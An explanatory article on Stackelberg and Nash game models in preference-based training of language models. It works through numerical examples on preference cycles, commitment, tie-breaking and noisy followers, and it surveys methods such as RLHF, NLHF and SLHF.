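# Stackelberg games in AI alignment and the aggregation of preferences

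## Commitment, response and training on human preferences

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the Leader, commits to a course of action, and the other, the Follower, observes the commitment and then responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this situation in a 1934 book on market structure, for firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that can fix its output before its rival chooses can earn more than it would if both chose at once, because the rival has to take that output as given when choosing its own.

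Since 2024, researchers have applied the same model to the training of language models on human preferences. Developers tune chat models partly by asking people which of two responses they prefer, and people disagree. Some researchers cast two language models as Leader and Follower. Others pair a model with the reward signal it trains on or with worst-case data, or pair the developer with the people who give feedback. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, that sequential play brings commitment and asymmetry into alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Whether sequential play makes a trained model harder to exploit, and how it affects disagreements among the people whose preferences are used, depends on elementary game theory and the details of preference training.

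### A game in which commitment pays

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up gives the row player one unit more than Down whatever the column player does (1 instead of 0 against Left, and 3 instead of 2 against Right). The column player can work this out and chooses Left, the better response to Up. The outcome is Up-Left, which gives the row player 1.

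Now suppose the row player commits to Down and the column player sees this. The column player gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, and so chooses Right, which gives the row player 2. Committing to Down doubles the row player's payoff, even though the other move is better for the row player in both columns.

A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Up-Left is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the Leader's best commitment, given that the Follower will best-respond, and that response. Let J₁(a, b) and J₂(a, b) be the payoffs of the Leader and the Follower when the Leader plays a and the Follower plays b. The Follower responds to a with b(a), the b that maximises J₂(a, b), and the Leader picks the a that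 maximises J₁(a, b(a)). The Leader therefore accounts for how its choice changes the Follower's, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's strategy as fixed.

Down-Right is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the game but not a Nash equilibrium, because a row player who could move again would switch to Up and get 3. Announcing Down is therefore not enough, since, as Conitzer points out, a column player who hears "I will play Down" from someone still free to play Up will expect Up and go Left. The Leader must be unable to backtrack, and the Follower must see the commitment before moving. (A Leader who can commit to a probability mix over moves may do better still, though the result can then depend on how the Follower breaks ties.) A model of training as a Stackelberg game therefore has to specify what binds the first player to its choice and exactly what the second player sees.

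### Learning a score from comparisons

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y. The model is a *policy*, written π(y | x), which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. People find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. The *preference function* p(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' for prompt x.

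Take a single prompt with three candidate responses, A, B and C, and 100 annotators. Forty of them rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. The three rankings come from Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, who leave the proportions general. With these numbers the head-to-head votes are:

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
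|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 | 35 |
| B against C | 75 | 25 |
| C against A | 60 | 40 |

So p(A ≻ B) is 0.65, p(B ≻ C) is 0.75 and p(C ≻ A) is 0.60.

The usual way to train on such data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of good responses. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of responses, and people choose the one they prefer in each pair. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). Finally, the developer trains the policy to produce responses that score well.

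To get from choices to scores, developers most often use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as giving each item a hidden positive strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. An item's score is the logarithm of its strength. If B is three times as strong as C, people choose B three times out of four, and the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. To fit the model, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The loss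 is large when the rejected response has the higher score.

The training of the policy then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π shifts probability towards responses that π_ref seldom gives. The number τ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it saw in training, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

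This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the reference policy, and τ controls how strongly. Suppose B and C are the only responses, the reference policy gives them equally often, and B scores ln 3 higher than C. At τ = 1, the trained policy produces B three times as often as C, which happens to match the 75–25 split among the annotators. At τ = 0.1, the odds become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the quarter of annotators who prefer C will practically never see it.

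Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues propose, rearranges the formula so that developers can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has the same limitation that the 100 annotators expose.

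### A cycle that no score can reproduce

Giving A, B and C one score each cannot represent these preferences. Sixty-five annotators prefer A to B, so r(A) must exceed r(B). Seventy-five prefer B to C, so r(B) must exceed r(C), and therefore r(A) must exceed r(C). But 60 annotators prefer C to A, which requires the opposite. Changing the formula that turns scores into probabilities would not help, because the argument uses only the order of the scores.

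Each of the 100 annotators has a consistent ranking, and the *preference cycle* appears only when someone pools the rankings. The group has no *Condorcet winner*, which is an option that a majority prefers to every other option.

A reward model fitted to these people will still return scores, but Pásztor and colleagues observe that the winner then depends on which pairs the developer collected. If the data compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the model ranks A first. If a different pair is missing, B or C comes first. In the first case, the scores fit the two collected pairs exactly but imply that 85 percent of annotators would choose A over C, when the true figure is 40 percent. The training loss would not reveal this error because the data contain no comparison of A with C. Collecting all three pairs removes the dependence on which pair is missing, but fitting the model still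 involves a choice of voting rule. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider a weak requirement for a reward model, that y must score higher than y' whenever a majority prefers y to y'. They prove that, leaving exact ties aside, scores that meet this requirement exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

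Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6 percent were cyclic. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem assumes that each annotator draws a ranking independently from a common random process in which no response is overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, so it fits matters of taste better than questions with a plainly correct answer. A cycle can also be harmless. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the fourth is clearly the one to give. A cycle causes trouble when there is no Condorcet winner, which also becomes the normal case under the same assumptions. With three annotators, the chance that a winner exists shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

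Pásztor and colleagues looked for cycles in a trained preference function. They compared every pair among 20 responses to each prompt and found a cycle for 57 percent of prompts. Their "annotators" were five reward models with equal votes, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons ranged from 59 to 78 percent, so some of the cycles may be noise. Twenty responses also contain 1,140 triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough to count the prompt as cyclic. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles. The measurement shows that cycles arise easily when a developer combines several criteria by majority, but it is weaker evidence of how often groups of people have cyclic preferences.

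### Playing one policy against another

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace scores with a *preference model*, which takes two responses together and estimates the preference function directly. Such a model can represent the cycle by giving 65, 75 and 60 as its three outputs. Given enough data, it also estimates the same quantity for a pair however often that pair appears, so it avoids most of the reward model's dependence on which comparisons are chosen.

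A preference model does not by itself say what to produce, because every option loses to something. The answer from Munos and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google DeepMind, is to set two policies against each other. *Nash learning from human feedback*, or NLHF, looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π' of E[ p(π ≻ π' | x) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ]

where p(π ≻ π' | x) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to a response from π', and the expectation runs over prompts. The opponent π' tries to push the whole expression down. Its own penalty carries a plus sign because departing from the reference policy costs the opponent as well. One side's gain is the other's loss, the two sides are in symmetrical positions, and for any τ above zero the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both play the same policy. With no penalty, an equilibrium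 policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

For the 100 annotators, the unpenalised equilibrium is to give A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. This mixture wins exactly half the votes on average against A, B or C alone. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the equilibrium consists of a single response only if there is a Condorcet winner.

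Munos and colleagues see this as a benefit because the policy reflects the diversity of the people whose preferences it is trained on, while Pásztor and colleagues object that some applications need the same answer every time. The example only partly supports the first view. Every annotator's favourite gets some probability, but the probabilities are not proportional to the size of the groups. B, the favourite of 35 annotators, appears 20 percent of the time, while C, the favourite of 25, appears 30 percent.

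### Choosing something that survives a reply

Both players in NLHF move at once. Pásztor and colleagues at ETH Zürich instead let the Follower see the Leader's actual response before replying, an approach they call *Stackelberg learning from human feedback*, or SLHF. The Leader therefore has to anticipate the best reply to each response. If it offers A, the Follower replies with C, and 40 of the 100 annotators prefer the Leader's response. If it offers B, the Follower replies with A and the Leader keeps 35; if it offers C, the Follower replies with B and the Leader keeps 25. So the Leader commits to A, even though 60 annotators prefer the reply. Moving in turn does not always change the Leader's best strategy. Conitzer notes that when the players' interests are exactly opposed, a Leader who commits to a probability mix should choose the same mix as in a Nash equilibrium, provided the Follower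 sees only the probabilities. In SLHF, the best strategy changes because the Follower sees the response itself. Against such a Follower, the Nash mixture of A, B and C keeps 34.5 votes on average, while always answering A keeps 40.

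## Deciding who moves first and what the second player sees

SLHF gives both roles to language models. Other researchers have cast different players, and some have put the same two players in opposite orders.

The clearest example of a choice over who moves first is between the policy and the reward model. When a developer repeats RLHF, the reward model trains on comparisons between the policy's latest responses, so each shapes the other. STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024), which Cai and colleagues cover in their survey, makes the policy the Leader, as does *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put the reward model first. Putting the policy first suits a developer who worries that today's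 responses will distort tomorrow's reward model, because the policy can be trained with that effect in mind. If the developer instead wants to know which reward model would lead to the best policy, the reward model goes first and is chosen by anticipating how the policy will react.

In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against an imaginary Follower that shifts the preference data in the most damaging way within a set limit. They call this Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO). In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use two policies again but change the payoff, so that the Follower looks for replies on which several preference models disagree and the Leader looks for responses that leave little room for disagreement.

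The Follower can also be a group of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer will combine their answers. Collecting data then becomes a problem of *mechanism design*, the study of rules that are announced in advance and turn people's reports into outcomes.

| Leader, then Follower | What the Leader commits to | What the Follower sees | Failure the design guards against |
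|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, then policy (SLHF) | One response to the prompt | The prompt and that response | Picking a response that loses heavily to some reply |
| Policy, then policy (Formenti and colleagues) | One response to the prompt | The prompt and that response | Unnoticed errors in preference models |
| Policy, then reward model (STA-RLHF, Gauthier and colleagues) | The policy's parameters | Responses that the policy generates | A policy that exploits the reward model's errors and reinforces them through new data |
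| Policy, then worst-case preference data (SGPO) | The policy's parameters | How strongly the policy favours the chosen response in each training pair | Noisy or shifted preference labels |
| Reward model, then policy (PARL) | The reward model's parameters | The rewards | Fitting rewards as if the feedback data did not depend on the policy |
| Reward provider, then policy (reward shaping) | A reward model, which may exaggerate the user's preferences | That reward model | Biases that the KL penalty carries over from the starting model |
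| Developer, then annotators (mechanism design) | A rule for turning reports into a model | The rule | Misreporting to pull the model one's own way |

The third column matters as much as the first because, in some of these games, who goes first makes no difference unless the Follower sees more than the Leader's probabilities.

### When moving first changes nothing

Without KL penalties, two policies that compete for the annotators' votes are playing a *constant-sum* game. Every vote the Leader loses goes to the Follower, and if both give the same response they split the votes evenly. Such a game is equivalent to a *zero-sum* game, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero. John von Neumann proved the central result about these games, the *minimax theorem*, in 1928:

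max over σ₁, min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂, max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' probability mixes over their moves, and u₁ is the first player's average payoff. On the left side of the equation, player 1 commits to a mix and player 2 answers with whatever hurts player 1 most. On the right, player 2 commits and player 1 answers. Since the two sides are equal, neither player gains or loses by going first, as long as the second player sees the probabilities and not the move drawn from them. This theorem is why, as Conitzer points out, the Leader should commit to a Nash mix in such a game.

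The 100 annotators make this concrete. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the Leader gives A, B and C. Its average share of the votes depends on the Follower's reply:

- against A, 0.50a + 0.35b + 0.60c
- against B, 0.65a + 0.50b + 0.25c
- against C, 0.40a + 0.75b + 0.50c

A Follower who knows the mix picks the reply with the lowest total, so the Leader wants the lowest of the three totals to be as high as possible. That lowest total cannot exceed 0.50, because the Follower could always copy the Leader's mix, and two identical mixes split the votes evenly. Setting all three totals to 0.50 gives a = 2.5b and c = 1.5b. The probabilities must add up to one, so a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 0.3. This is the Nash mixture, and it gives the Leader 0.50 whether the Leader announces it first or both players choose at once.

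In the general solution that Pásztor and colleagues give for these three rankings, each response appears with a probability equal to the margin in the vote between the other two. B beats C by 75 to 25, which gives A 50 percent. C beats A by 60 to 40, which gives B 20 percent, and A beats B by 65 to 35, which gives C 30 percent. B therefore appears less often than C, even though more annotators rank B first. If the Leader instead gave each response in proportion to its supporters (40, 35 and 25 percent), a Follower who always replied with A would limit the Leader's payoff to 0.4725.

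Committing to Down helped the row player in the earlier two-by-two game because the row player could gain without lowering the column player's payoff. In a constant-sum game, the Leader can gain only what the Follower loses, and the Follower moves last.

### When the Follower sees the response itself

For a single prompt without penalties, letting the Follower read the drawn response, as SLHF does, changes the Leader's problem from the first of these lines to the second:

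Follower sees the probabilities: max over π, min over y' of Σ π(y) p(y ≻ y')

Follower sees the response: max over π of Σ π(y) · [min over y' of p(y ≻ y')]

Both sums run over the Leader's possible responses y. In the first line, the Follower has to choose one reply y' that does well against the whole mix. In the second, the minimum has moved inside the sum, so the Follower can choose a different reply for each response. As before, that leaves the Leader 0.40 with A, 0.35 with B and 0.25 with C. The Nash mixture therefore earns

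0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345

| Leader's policy | Follower sees only the probabilities | Follower sees the response |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 0.50 | 0.345 |
| Always A | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Randomising protects the Leader in the first column because no single reply beats every response. C beats A but loses badly to B, so a Follower who has to guess will sometimes guess wrong. A Follower who has read the response can always pick the best reply to it. The Leader's score is then a weighted average of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which cannot exceed its largest term, so the Leader does best by putting all the weight on A.

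The same thing happens outside constant-sum games. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixed strategy differs from picking a move at random and then committing to it. Suppose the row player in the two-by-two game commits to playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. A column player who knows only these odds does slightly better with Right, so the row player averages 2.49, more than the 2 from committing to Down outright. But if the column player sees which move was drawn, they answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the row player's average falls to 1.51, less than the 2 from always playing Down.

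The 0.50 in the table is not evidence that the Nash mixture contains better responses than A, because the two columns describe opponents of different strength. Which column a developer should care about depends on how the response will be used. If users read a draft and then ask for a better one, the second column applies, because whatever writes the new reply can see the draft. The first column applies if users compare answers that two systems wrote without seeing each other's.

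A KL penalty brings some randomness back. Suppose that the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and that only the Leader pays a penalty. The Leader's best policy then has the same form as in reward training, with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 as the scores. At τ = 0.1 the Leader gives A about 55 percent of the time, B 33 percent and C 12 percent. At τ = 0.01 it gives A more than 99 percent of the time. This randomness comes entirely from the penalty. It does not protect the Leader from the Follower, and it reduces the Leader's votes.

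### When the view is partial

Many second players see the first player's move imperfectly. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) argues that in machine learning the move is seldom fully visible or fully hidden, because data reach the second player with noise, rounding and distortion. In the paper's model, the Follower knows the Leader's probabilities and gets a noisy view of each move. Athanasakos and Perlaza prove that the Leader does no better than it would if its move were hidden and no worse than if its move were fully visible. For the annotators, these limits are 0.50 and 0.40, respectively.

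In a simpler kind of partial view, the Follower sees the response with probability q and otherwise knows only the Leader's probabilities. Up to q = 0.4, the Nash mixture is still the Leader's best choice. Between q = 0.4 and q = 0.875, the Leader does best by giving A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, which keeps 0.47 of the votes when the response is hidden and 0.39 when it is visible. Above q = 0.875, always giving A is best. The Leader can therefore gain by randomising less even when the Follower is not certain to see the response.

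The Follower may also be unsure of the probabilities, for instance when it has only a sample of the Leader's past moves. A reward model that trains on a few thousand of a policy's responses is in this position. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that in most games that are not zero-sum, even an infinitesimal amount of such uncertainty spoils the payoff from the ideal commitment. In the two-by-two game, the row player does best by committing to Down just over 50 percent of the time, but the column player switches to Left if it thinks the share is below 50 percent. If the column player judges a 51 percent commitment from 100 past moves, it will count fewer than 50 Downs about 38 percent of the time and go Left, which lowers the row player's average from 2.49 to about 1.7. Committing to 60 percent Down would earn only 2.40 even if the column player knew the probabilities,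 but the column player now misjudges it less than 2 percent of the time, so the average stays near 2.4. The paper's remedy is similar. The Leader moves its commitment slightly away from the switching point, and gets closer to the ideal payoff as the Follower collects more observations.

### Testing a real case

To be the Leader, a part of a training process must meet Conitzer's condition that the Leader cannot backtrack. A reward provider who hands over a finished reward model meets it, because the policy then trains against fixed scores. A policy still in training does not, because the next update will change it. A developer who announces a rule for combining annotations meets it only by sticking to the rule once the annotations are in. That commitment matters for formal guarantees of honesty. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines strategyproofness, roughly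 the property that no annotator can gain by misreporting, for a given mapping from everyone's data to a trained policy. If the developer later changes the mapping, a guarantee for the original one no longer applies to the annotators' actual situation.

When the Follower is a model, the developer can easily check whether it observes the commitment, because the developer controls its input. Whether human Followers observe it is an empirical question. Annotators who don't know how the developer will use their answers cannot best-respond to the rule, although they may still answer carelessly or with an agenda.

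When neither player's move is fixed, a difference in speed can substitute for commitment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) matches the Leader to the slow outer loop of a training process and the Follower to the fast inner loop. If the Follower has nearly finished adapting before the Leader moves again, the Leader's current position works like a commitment. Gauthier and colleagues rely on this when they treat the policy as Leader, an interpretation that holds when the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates. If the policy instead trains to convergence between changes to the reward model, the reward model becomes the Leader.

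*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. It shows that learning can settle into a Stackelberg equilibrium with either side as Leader, depending on how often the algorithm updates. Letting the people lead sometimes lowered the risk for both sides. The paper compares the two orders only for linear and logistic regression with simple utilities for the people, and it assumes that people adapt at a fixed speed. Its results are therefore a reason to check the order in preference training, but they don't show which order is better there.

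Speed determines who responds to whom, but a Leader must also anticipate the response. Garrido-Merchán describes this anticipation as a second term in the Leader's gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a player's parameters. This term accounts for how the Leader's move will change the Follower's, and a simultaneous mover's gradient lacks it. Ordinary RLHF often lacks this anticipation. A developer who fits a reward model once and then trains a policy on it has put the reward model first, but has fitted it to the annotators' comparisons without considering what policy it would produce. The process has the timing of a Stackelberg game but may not reach a Stackelberg equilibrium.

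Cai and colleagues also sort the literature by timing. They call an interaction *synchronous* when both sides update within a shared round, and *sequential* when there is an explicit order of moves. Their synchronous group includes attacker-defender training, in which one model writes prompts meant to cause harmful answers and another learns to withstand them. Their sequential group includes STA-RLHF and SGPO. The split is useful for finding methods, but it does not establish what the second player sees. A defender reads the attacker's prompt before answering it, so each round has an order of moves even if the two models update together. Cai and colleagues also place SGPO under "orderly cooperation", although its Follower is an adversary that picks the worst data it can.

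The survey reports stronger formal guarantees for work on preference learning than for work on social interaction, simulation and long-term change, and Cai and colleagues caution that game models may simplify moral, cultural and institutional factors. The table of roles shows a similar divide. In SLHF and SGPO, the designer specifies both players' objectives and decides what the Follower sees, so the training problem is a Stackelberg game by construction. When the Followers are annotators, what they want from the model and how much they know about the rule are assumptions, and proving a theorem from those assumptions does not confirm them.

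## Choosing an equilibrium concept

A Stackelberg equilibrium requires the Follower to best-respond, but it doesn't specify which response the Follower chooses when two are equally good for it. Real Followers also make mistakes. Either problem can eliminate the Leader's gain from committing.

### When the Follower is indifferent

In the two-by-two game, suppose the Leader commits to Down with probability d. The Follower gets d from Right and 1 − d from Left, so it switches from Left to Right at d = 0.5. The Leader gets 3 − d if the Follower goes Right and 1 − d if it goes Left. At exactly d = 0.5 the Follower is indifferent, and the Leader gets either 2.5 or 0.5.

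A *strong*, or optimistic, Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the Follower breaks ties in the Leader's favour. A *weak*, or pessimistic, one assumes that it breaks them against the Leader. If x is the Leader's mix, BR(x) the set of the Follower's best responses to it and u_L the Leader's payoff, the two versions solve:

strong: max over x, max over j in BR(x) of u_L(x, j)

weak: max over x, min over j in BR(x) of u_L(x, j)

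The strong equilibrium of the game is d = 0.5, which gives the Leader 2.5. The game has no weak equilibrium. Commitments of 0.51 and 0.501 give the Leader 2.49 and 2.499, so moving closer to 0.5 always helps, but at 0.5 itself the pessimistic payoff drops to 0.5. A strong equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many moves, because the Leader's payoff at a switching point takes the higher of the two values. A weak equilibrium is guaranteed only under further conditions, such as when the Leader has finitely many commitments to choose from. If the Leader in this game could commit only to whole percentages, the weak equilibrium would be 51 percent.

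Most work on Stackelberg games uses the strong version, usually on the grounds that a Leader can give up a tiny amount to make its preferred response strictly best, as the move from 50 to 51 percent does. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this nudge sometimes fails. In a *security game*, a defender commits to a random schedule for protecting targets, and an attacker then picks one target. The paper's example has four targets and a single patrol, which must follow one of four fixed routes. In the strong equilibrium, the defender uses three of the routes a third of the time each and expects to lose 1/3, assuming that the indifferent attacker chooses target 2. But each route covers a fixed set of targets, and any small change to the schedule makes some other target more attractive than target 2. The smallest loss the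 defender can secure near that schedule is 2/3. Splitting the time almost evenly between the first and fourth routes instead holds the loss to about 1/2. The strong equilibrium therefore overstates the defender's payoff and selects the wrong schedule. The paper proposes an *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*, which ranks commitments by what the Leader can secure with a small nudge.

With several Leaders, the optimistic rule may not make sense. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) gives an example with two defenders, each responsible for one target. If both leave their targets unprotected and both assume that ties break in their favour, each expects the attacker to hit the other's target.

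In a constant-sum game, responses that are equally good for the Follower are also equally good for the Leader, so the strong and weak versions give the Leader the same payoff. SLHF without penalties is constant-sum, as is the game in which Formenti and colleagues have the Follower seek disagreement among preference models. In these games, ties between the Leader's own options still matter. If the three groups of annotators were the same size, A, B and C would each get a third of the votes against the best reply, and the Leader could always give any one of them in equilibrium. The Leader would be indifferent, but users would see different answers depending on the equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when both players' objectives include a KL penalty and the reference policy gives every response some probability. In the symmetric case, the reference policy then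 determines how often each answer appears.

### Followers that miss the best response

A Follower may misjudge the Leader's probabilities, have slightly different payoffs from those the Leader assumed, or fail to find its best response. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) covers all these cases with one number, δ. It assumes that the Follower chooses the response that is worst for the Leader among those whose payoff to the Follower is less than δ below the maximum.

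In the two-by-two game, if the Leader plays Down with probability d, Right is better than Left for the Follower by 2d − 1. To rule out Left, the Leader has to make this margin at least δ, so it commits to Down with probability (1 + δ)/2 and gets 2.5 − δ/2. At δ = 0.2, it plays Down with probability 0.6 and gets 2.4.

Gan and colleagues define robust equilibrium so that the Follower can't choose a response exactly δ below its best. If it could, the Leader would need a probability strictly above (1 + δ)/2. The Leader's payoff could then approach 2.5 − δ/2 but never reach it, so there would be no optimum, as in the weak equilibrium. They prove that under their definition a robust equilibrium exists in every finite game for every δ above zero.

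They also bound how much the Leader loses by being robust. The *inducibility gap*, Δ, is the largest margin by which the Leader can make any given move the Follower's best. In the two-by-two game it is 1, because always playing Down makes Right better for the Follower by 1, and always playing Up does the same for Left. If the Leader's payoffs are never negative and δ is smaller than Δ, the Leader loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of its strong-equilibrium payoff. At δ = 0.2 this guarantees the Leader 2.0, though it can get 2.4. The bound does not cover δ = 1, but the Leader can still get 2 there by always playing Down. For any larger δ, no commitment rules out Left, and the payoff falls to 1, which is the Leader's *maximin* payoff, the most it can be sure of whatever the Follower does.

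Planning for the maximin case from the start isn't a safe substitute for the robust commitment. Gan and colleagues construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the strong and maximin commitments each earn the Leader at least 0.25 less than the robust one when the Follower errs within δ.

The alternative is to model the errors. In a *quantal response*, an idea that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995, the Follower chooses better moves more often but not always:

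probability of j = exp(λ u_F(x, j)) / Σ_k exp(λ u_F(x, k))

Here u_F is the Follower's payoff, the sum runs over all its moves, and λ measures how reliably it picks the better ones. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, whatever the Leader does. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches a best response. A *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium* is the Leader's best commitment against such a Follower. This concept needs no tie-breaking rule, because the formula gives equal probabilities to equally good moves.

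The table compares several commitments in the two-by-two game under these assumptions. The near-best column uses δ = 0.2 and the quantal column uses λ = 10.

| Probability of Down | Ties help the Leader | Ties hurt the Leader | Worst near-best response | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 51% | 2.49 | 2.49 | 0.49 | 1.59 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.16 |
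| 68% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Raising the commitment from 50 to 51 percent breaks ties but helps little against a Follower who makes mistakes. Against the quantal Follower, the best commitment is about 68 percent.

The 1.50 in the first row stays the same however large λ is, because the Follower always splits evenly between equally good moves. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond Best Response* that if the Leader keeps its strong-equilibrium commitment as the Follower's noise shrinks toward zero, the Leader's payoff approaches the average over the tied responses, not the best of them. A Leader who adjusts its commitment to the noise can get close to the strong payoff, as long as it can make its preferred response strictly best for the Follower while giving up little payoff. In the two-by-two game, that Leader gets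 2.27 at λ = 10 and 2.47 at λ = 100.

Rahman and colleagues compared the strong equilibrium with planning for a quantal attacker in simulations of a defender who places decoys in a computer network. Identical machines gave the attacker many exact ties. The strong equilibrium overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in one game with five tied targets, and by about 17 points in another with nine. Planning for a quantal attacker gave better results in all 144 scenarios in which the defender's model of the attacker was wrong, and in all 25 settings of the game's parameters. The gains ranged from 46 to 175 percent. At moderate noise levels, the two plans were nearly identical, so most of the gain came from small shifts away from ties. Because the attackers were simulated, these figures show how much a defender can lose by trusting the tie-breaking rule, but they are little evidence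 of how real intruders choose.

The Leader's best payoff can fall and then rise as the Follower becomes less noisy. In the two-by-two game, it is 2 against a Follower who chooses at random, falls to about 1.5 near λ = 1, and then climbs towards 2.5 as λ increases. Rahman and colleagues found the same dip in their network games, where a moderately noisy attacker did the most damage.

### A KL penalty makes the Follower noisy

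A language model trained with a KL penalty is a quantal responder of a particular kind. Suppose the Follower sees the prompt x and the Leader's response y, and its training maximises the average payoff u(x, y, y') of its reply y', minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy ω_ref. Formenti and colleagues show that its best policy has the same form as the RLHF solution:

ω(y' | x, y) = ω_ref(y' | x, y) · exp(u(x, y, y') / τ) / Z(x, y)

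This is also the quantal formula with λ = 1/τ and an extra weight for each reply. If the reference policy gives all replies equal probability, the weights cancel and leave the ordinary quantal response. *Responding to Promises* (2024) obtains this case by adding to the Follower's objective an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability across replies. It shows that the Follower's behaviour then changes smoothly with the Leader's mix, without the sudden switch at d = 0.5.

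The weights make the errors uneven. In the example with 100 annotators, when the Leader answers A, the Follower's share of the votes is 0.60 if it replies with C, 0.50 if it repeats A and 0.35 if it replies with B. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three equally often, the trained Follower replies with C 69 percent of the time, and A gets 44 votes on average. If the reference policy instead gives C only 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the trained Follower replies with C about 4 percent of the time, and A gets 52 votes on average.

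A developer who saw only the second result would think that A wins on average against a trained opponent, although 60 annotators prefer C. The Follower misses its best reply, C, because its reference policy seldom produces it. Lowering τ to 0.01 makes the Follower reply with C more than 99 percent of the time. If the reference policy never produced C, no value of τ would help, which is why the uniqueness theorem of Formenti and colleagues requires reference policies that give every response some probability.

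### When commitment cannot hurt

Conitzer argues that in a two-player game, a Leader who commits optimally does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous version, if ties break in the Leader's favour. The Leader can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and every move the Follower used there is still a best response. A different commitment may give the Leader a higher payoff.

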